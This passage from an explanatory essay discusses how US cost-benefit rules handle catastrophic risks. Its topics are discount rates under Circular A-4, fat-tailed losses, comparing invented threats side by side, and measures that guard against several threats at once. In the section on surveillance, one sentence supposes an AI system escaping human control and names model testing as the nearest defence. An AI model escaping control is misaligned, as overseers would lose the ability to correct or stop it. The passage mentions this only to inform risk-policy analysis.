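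That version is in force again. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, experts objected to the reversal, citing the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. The wider requirement for cost-benefit analysis is also disputed. In November 2026, according to Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026), two researchers at the Tax Law Center argued that tax and transfer rules should be exempt.

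The reversal matters for catastrophes because the two versions discount future losses at different rates. The 2023 circular set a default rate of 2 per cent a year, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The restored circular requires agencies to use both 3 and 7 per cent (*Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). The table shows the present value of a future loss of 1 trillion dollars at each rate.

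| When the loss happens | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $820 billion | $744 billion | $508 billion |
| In 50 years | $372 billion | $228 billion | $34 billion |

The old rates therefore greatly weaken the case for preventing a disaster 50 years away, but they make less difference to the case for AI safeguards if the danger comes within a decade, as many of the most worried people expect.

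The 2003 circular also gives little help when the odds are unknown. The legal scholar Daniel Farber argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) that its guidance on uncertain catastrophes is vague and may have been out of date even when OMB wrote it. He adds in a companion paper, *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), that leaving such catastrophes out can seriously skew an analysis.

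In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Institute for Law & AI, 2022), Phillips-Robins proposed three changes. The circular would direct agencies to quantify catastrophic risks as far as possible and to explain in words why a policy makes sense. Non-binding principles would encourage each agency to keep a register of such risks and not to ignore one merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work, with expert estimates of probability and size, the uncertainty in those estimates, and proposals for reducing the danger.

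The annual report is the most useful of these for AI, because Circular A-4 applies only to formal regulations. The voluntary accord of September 2026 was not a regulation, so the circular did not require anyone to estimate what it would achieve. A yearly report would cover a danger whether or not an agency planned a rule about it. It would also record officials' estimates of the odds, which researchers could compare with later budgets. But an agency could treat the report as paperwork. Phillips-Robins himself notes that existing requirements for agencies to plan their priorities appear to have little practical effect.

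In a follow-up comment, the same institute, LawAI (2023), asked OMB to make clear that catastrophic threats count as important effects even when they are very unlikely. The 2025 order instead directed agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and to offset the new costs. A rule that cost 100 million dollars a year and prevented 1 billion in expected losses would easily pass a benefit-cost test, but the agency would still have to find the offsetting cuts. The order exempts regulations related to national and homeland security, which might cover some rules on AI and biological weapons.

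### When the arithmetic goes wrong

Phillips-Robins doesn't want officials to rely on the numbers alone, partly because many catastrophes have fat tails. This means that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would predict. In his example, if monthly changes in the American stock market had followed a bell curve, the largest rise between 1871 and 2021 would have been about 16 per cent, but it was 50.3 per cent. Pandemics have fat tails too, so the few worst ones account for most of the deaths.

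The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions about how people value money, the expected loss becomes infinite if the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as its size increases. This would imply that society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention, which is absurd. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss, for example at the value of human survival, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap they choose.

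Phillips-Robins also worries about proposals with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. He suggests that officials should trust a claim less when it is both large and uncertain, and combine it with what they know about similar programmes. Suppose that the benefits of past programmes followed a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 lives, and that errors in new claims follow a bell curve too. Then:

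best estimate = claimed benefit × 10² / (10² + error²)

If a programme is claimed to save 20 lives, with a standard error of 10, the best estimate is 10 lives. If the claim is 1,000 lives, with a standard error of 1,000, the best estimate is only 0.1. An official should therefore give less weight to the larger claim.

This is a reasonable defence against invented catastrophes, but it works only if programmes with enormous benefits are extraordinarily rare. If disasters have fat tails, preventing one could sometimes save far more lives than any past programme did, and an official who used this formula would reject some sound warnings along with the invented ones.

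### Judging several threats side by side

Officials can judge a probability more easily when they see it beside others. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people needed comparison scenarios to tell low probabilities apart, and comparisons with familiar risks helped somewhat in the studies of outrage. An official who reads about three threats on one page can roughly compare their likelihoods instead of relying only on her reaction to one.

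The three threats in the table are invented. The dread scores stand for how upsetting people find each description, from 0 to 10.

| Threat | Dread | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered plague | 9 | 0.02% | $10 trillion | $2 billion |
| Influenza pandemic | 5 | 2% | $1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Collapse of payment systems | 2 | 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion |

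The plague is the most frightening scenario but has the lowest expected loss. An official who budgeted according to fear would spend the least on the payment systems, although their expected loss is five times the plague's.

The comparison also shows how wrong the estimate for the plague would have to be to change the ranking. The plague would rank above the payment systems if its yearly probability were above 0.1 per cent, and above influenza if it were above 0.2 per cent. Forecasts for a real human-caused epidemic fall on both sides of these thresholds, so the official shouldn't treat the ranking as settled. The most useful thing for her to find out is whether the plague's probability is nearer to 0.02 or 0.2 per cent.

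Officials need more than either ranking to decide where to spend the next billion dollars. Suppose that a billion a year would remove half the risk from the plague, a tenth of the risk from influenza or 40 per cent of the risk to payment systems. The benefits would be 1 billion, 2 billion and 4 billion dollars a year, respectively. The best investment would be in protecting payment systems, although that threat is the least frightening and doesn't have the largest expected loss.

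In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out at the research organisation RAND, assessing AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They compared these threats using common outcomes: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society and reduced human capability. This avoids converting every harm into money, but an official who needs one ranking still has to decide how much instability is as bad as a given number of deaths.

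Comparing risks has other weaknesses. In surveys that Sunstein reviewed, some people ignored differences in probability even when they saw them side by side. Whoever chooses the comparison can also influence how likely a danger seems, since almost any danger looks likely next to an asteroid strike and unlikely next to seasonal flu. Requiring every agency to use a fixed list of comparisons would make this harder.

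### Measures that work against several threats

Officials can also choose measures that would be useful even if they were wrong about the frightening scenario. For example, a disease surveillance system that detects an unusual infection early helps whether the source is an attacker, a laboratory accident or an animal market. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, although doctors had reported no cases of paralysis, and the health service offered boosters to children aged one to nine.

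Suppose an early-warning network would cut losses from the invented influenza pandemic by 5 per cent and from the invented plague by 10 per cent. A stockpile of plague vaccine would cut losses from the plague by 60 per cent but do nothing about influenza. Each costs 1 billion dollars a year. The table shows the yearly savings if the plague is a tenth as likely as the official thinks, exactly as likely, or ten times as likely.

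| Plague's true yearly probability | Savings from the network | Savings from the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | $1.02 billion | $0.12 billion |
| 0.02% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 0.2% | $3 billion | $12 billion |

The network covers its cost in every case, because it saves 1 billion dollars from influenza alone. The stockpile wastes most of the money spent on it if the official has overestimated the plague.

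But if all three probabilities are equally plausible, the stockpile saves an average of 4.4 billion dollars a year and the broader network only 1.7 billion. An official who cares only about the average should buy the stockpile. The network is the better choice for an official who suspects that the highest probability is exaggerated, or who would lose public support by spending heavily on a danger that never appeared.

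The American government faced a similar choice after 2001, between stockpiling anthrax vaccine and stockpiling masks. A good surveillance system is hard to value. In 2022 Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment that tried to value reducing the risk of pandemics, preventing bioterrorism or regulating misaligned AI.

Surveillance also has limits that a simple calculation can leave out. It saves nobody if the government can't act on the warning, and a laboratory that tests only for known viruses could miss an engineered one. It also doesn't help against an AI system that escapes human control. The closest equivalent for AI is general testing of new models, since the same institute can look for biological, cyber and other dangerous abilities.

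### False precision and lost urgency

Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. The 2 billion dollars in the example depends on a probability that nobody could verify, and the official may forget this once the figure is in a budget document. Phillips-Robins acknowledges this danger and would treat such results as pointers to the right policy rather than definitive answers. It helps to report a range and the probability at which the decision would change.

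Officials can also manipulate the numbers. In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, Farber (2026) calls the savings that the EPA claimed from repealing environmental rules a "house of cards". A government can also leave out an inconvenient harm. In its *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), the White House told agencies that the circumstances requiring them to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions would be "few to none". These cases are a reason to distrust official figures, but not to do without them. Farber could attack the EPA's claim because the agency had published it, whereas an official who relies on dread gives critics much less to check.

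Another objection is that taking the emotion out of a decision may make officials indifferent again. An official who reads "0.02 per cent a year" without the story may treat the plague as if it could never happen. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has allowed agencies to do this with some small and uncertain risks. Stories may counteract this indifference, since they raised support for satellite security in an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

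Banning vivid scenarios from briefings would therefore be a mistake. Briefings could instead include the odds over a longer period, which are harder to dismiss. A yearly chance of 0.02 per cent, for example, is about 0.6 per cent over 30 years. Before a demonstration such as Casagrande's test tubes, officials could also write down how likely an attack would have to be for them to fund a particular defence. If the demonstration then convinced an official that an attack would be worse than she had thought, she would have a good reason to lower that threshold. If she lowered it without changing her view of the harm or the defence, she would have to explain why.
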